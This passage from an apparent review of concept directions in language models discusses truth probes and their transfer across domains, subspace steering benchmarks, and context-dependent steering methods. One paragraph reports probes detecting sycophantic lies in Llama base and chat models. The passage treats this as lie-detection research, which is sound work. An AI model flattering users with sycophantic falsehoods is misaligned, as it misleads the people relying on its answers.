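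A probe trained on all the data together did well in every domain. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain merely fails to find it. They call a direction general if it separates true from false in every domain, and the joint probe's direction does. But this doesn't mean that the domains share a concept direction. As with the classifier trained on cats, dogs and cars together, a probe along the sum of perpendicular directions can work in every domain. With two directions as clear as night-time in the toy example, that probe's AUROC would be 0.98 on both domains, while a probe along one domain's direction would score 0.50 on the other domain. Ying and colleagues observed much the same pattern. A joint probe that succeeded on a kind of lie absent from its training data would be better evidence of a shared direction.

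Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ and test data with covariance Σ, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The measure ignores directions in which the test data hardly vary, which matters here because the data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. But it is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate with it must do well, so the 98% does little to explain why some domains agree. The result does support the earlier warning against comparing classifiers' weights by their ordinary cosine.

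To look for directions specific to one domain, the researchers first removed four directions that worked in every domain, then trained new probes on what remained. These probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in others. Some of them might track incidental features of how the statements were written, which the check on wording in *How High Is 0.6?* could reveal. But steering the model by adding the domain-specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers, which suggests that they track more than these features. Adding the general direction slightly lowered performance, so the most widely shared direction was not the most useful for changing the output.

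Whether two domains share a direction also depends on how the model was trained, not only on the concepts. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes for the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, which were trained as assistants, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B.

### Concepts with many instances

Unlike "true", "animal" has many instances, such as lions, owls and frogs, so it isn't obvious that one direction can represent it. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models.

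Several of the methods return an affine subspace, which is a set of points

b + Lq

where b is an offset, the columns of L are a few perpendicular directions, and q contains the amount of each. The offset was the mean activation just before the model names an instance of the concept. In the language of classes, b describes what animals have in common, while L describes how lions differ from owls.

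To test a subspace, Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from it and mixed each one into the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request. Another model rated the output from 0 to 2 on four criteria: whether the concept appeared, whether the text was fluent, whether it followed the request, and how varied the examples of the concept were. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so a method that lacks variety, for example by always producing the same animal, scores badly.

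| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, with offset | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Differences of means between instances, with offset | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Single difference of means, no offset | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Random directions around the offset | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

PCA and the pairwise differences of means are practically tied, and the algebra makes this unsurprising. The pairwise method takes the difference between the mean activations of every two instances and keeps the leading directions. For K instances with means μᵢ and overall mean μ,

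Σ (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs = K · Σ (μᵢ − μ)(μᵢ − μ)ᵀ

so the pairwise method is the same as PCA on the centroids. The PCA in the table used individual activations, which adds only the variation within each instance.

Both methods beat the single difference of means, though only narrowly in Llama. Most of the advantage seems to come from the offset. When Appapogu and colleagues set the offset b to zero, the subspace methods' scores fell clearly in all four models. With the offset, increasing the number of directions from 1 to 16 changed the scores only slightly. But the offset is not enough by itself, since random directions around it did badly in every model except the smallest. This is a harsh test because the random baseline adds noise along thousands of axes instead of at most 16.

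The comparison is also unfair to single directions. By the published description, the benchmark draws the amount of a direction from a normal distribution centred on zero. Without an offset, about half the samples point away from the concept, whereas ordinary steering would use only the positive side. When the researchers added the vector in the usual way, the output tended to collapse to a few instances. So the benchmark shows that a single direction is poor at producing a variety of animals, but not that animals lack a common direction. The importance of the offset b suggests that they have one, because subtracting the mean of other text from b gives the difference of means for "animal".

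Prompting the model to mention the concept gave the best average score in the three larger models, and no steering method consistently beat it. The main exception was the days of the week, where a closed curve through the seven days scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 1.87 for prompting and 1.79 for PCA. This fits the earlier finding that models arrange the days in a circle. In Llama and Qwen, prompting still scored higher than the curve.

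### Does the direction depend on the context?

Two papers from 2026 argue that one fixed vector is too simple even for concepts with two values. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, start from the question of how to turn one cloud of activations into another while moving the points as little as possible. If both clouds are normally distributed, with means m₁ and m₂, the best map is

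T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁)

where the matrix A reshapes the first cloud to match the second. If the clouds have the same covariance, A is the identity matrix and every point moves by m₂ − m₁, the difference of means. A single steering vector is therefore the best choice only when the concept shifts the activations without changing their spread.

Real activations may also form several clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues divide both sets of examples into clusters, pair the clusters across the sets to minimize the total mismatch, and steer each input by a weighted average of the shifts for nearby clusters. They report that this controlled models of 3 to 32 billion parameters better than one global vector did.

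Several clusters can share one direction. In the toy example, the night and day pictures each form three clusters, for cats, dogs and cars. The closest overall matching pairs cats with cats, dogs with dogs and cars with cars. All three shifts are (0, 4), so the clustering method recovers the single shared direction.

The method can also find different shifts where the true direction is the same. In the earlier unequal version of the example, most cat pictures show night and most car pictures show day. Most day pictures show cars, but few night pictures do, so a matching consistent with the cluster sizes has to pair many daytime cars with night-time dogs and cats. The average shift is (0, 4) for cats, (−6, 4) for dogs and about (−7.3, 4) for cars, although night moves all three classes in the same way. Sets of texts with and without a concept often differ in topic too, so cluster-specific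 shifts can reflect the mix of topics. Comparing the differences of means within each topic would distinguish this effect from a real difference in direction.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the fixed concept directions and look elsewhere for the variation between inputs. They consider the difference between an input's current activation and one that would give a fluent output with the target concept, and write it as a sum over many concepts:

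v = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

The aᵢ are the same for every input, but the amounts αᵢ vary. For example, turning a recipe into a poem about the sea requires different changes from turning a news report into one. The line along v is the axis of the "cylinder". Because the concept vectors sum to v, their components perpendicular to v must cancel. A steering vector estimated from many inputs will not lie exactly along the v of any one of them, and the remainder falls mainly in a plane specific to that input, where it can either help the target concept or strengthen competing ones.

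Gao and colleagues prove that one can predict the size of this leftover part from the steering vector and v, but not whether it helps, because different combinations of concepts can add up to the same v. Their experiments on 100 concepts in several models fit this result. They also argue that overlap between concepts is unavoidable, since a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. This is true but may matter little in practice, because a wide layer can hold many nearly perpendicular directions.

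If Gao and colleagues are right, steering can be unreliable even when each concept has one shared direction. This could happen even without any overlap between concepts. Suppose the network outputs "night" whenever an activation is above zero on the night-time axis, and we add 4 units to every picture's activation. This changes the output for a picture that starts at −2 but not for one that starts at −5, although the direction is right for both. In this simple model, a shift in the right direction should at worst do nothing, so the model does not explain the failures in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, where steering moved about a third of questions the wrong way. Those failures could come from overlapping concepts, as Gao and colleagues propose, or from directions that really differ between questions.

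Steering results alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations. The comparison of languages is more direct evidence of context-dependence, because Yoo and colleagues estimated the direction separately in each language and repeated two of the estimates. The closest counterpart for shared directions is the work on DECODESHARE, where removing components that many tasks share lowered accuracy even on a task that wasn't used to estimate them. The two results are compatible, because a model can reuse a common set of directions across tasks and still combine them differently in each language.
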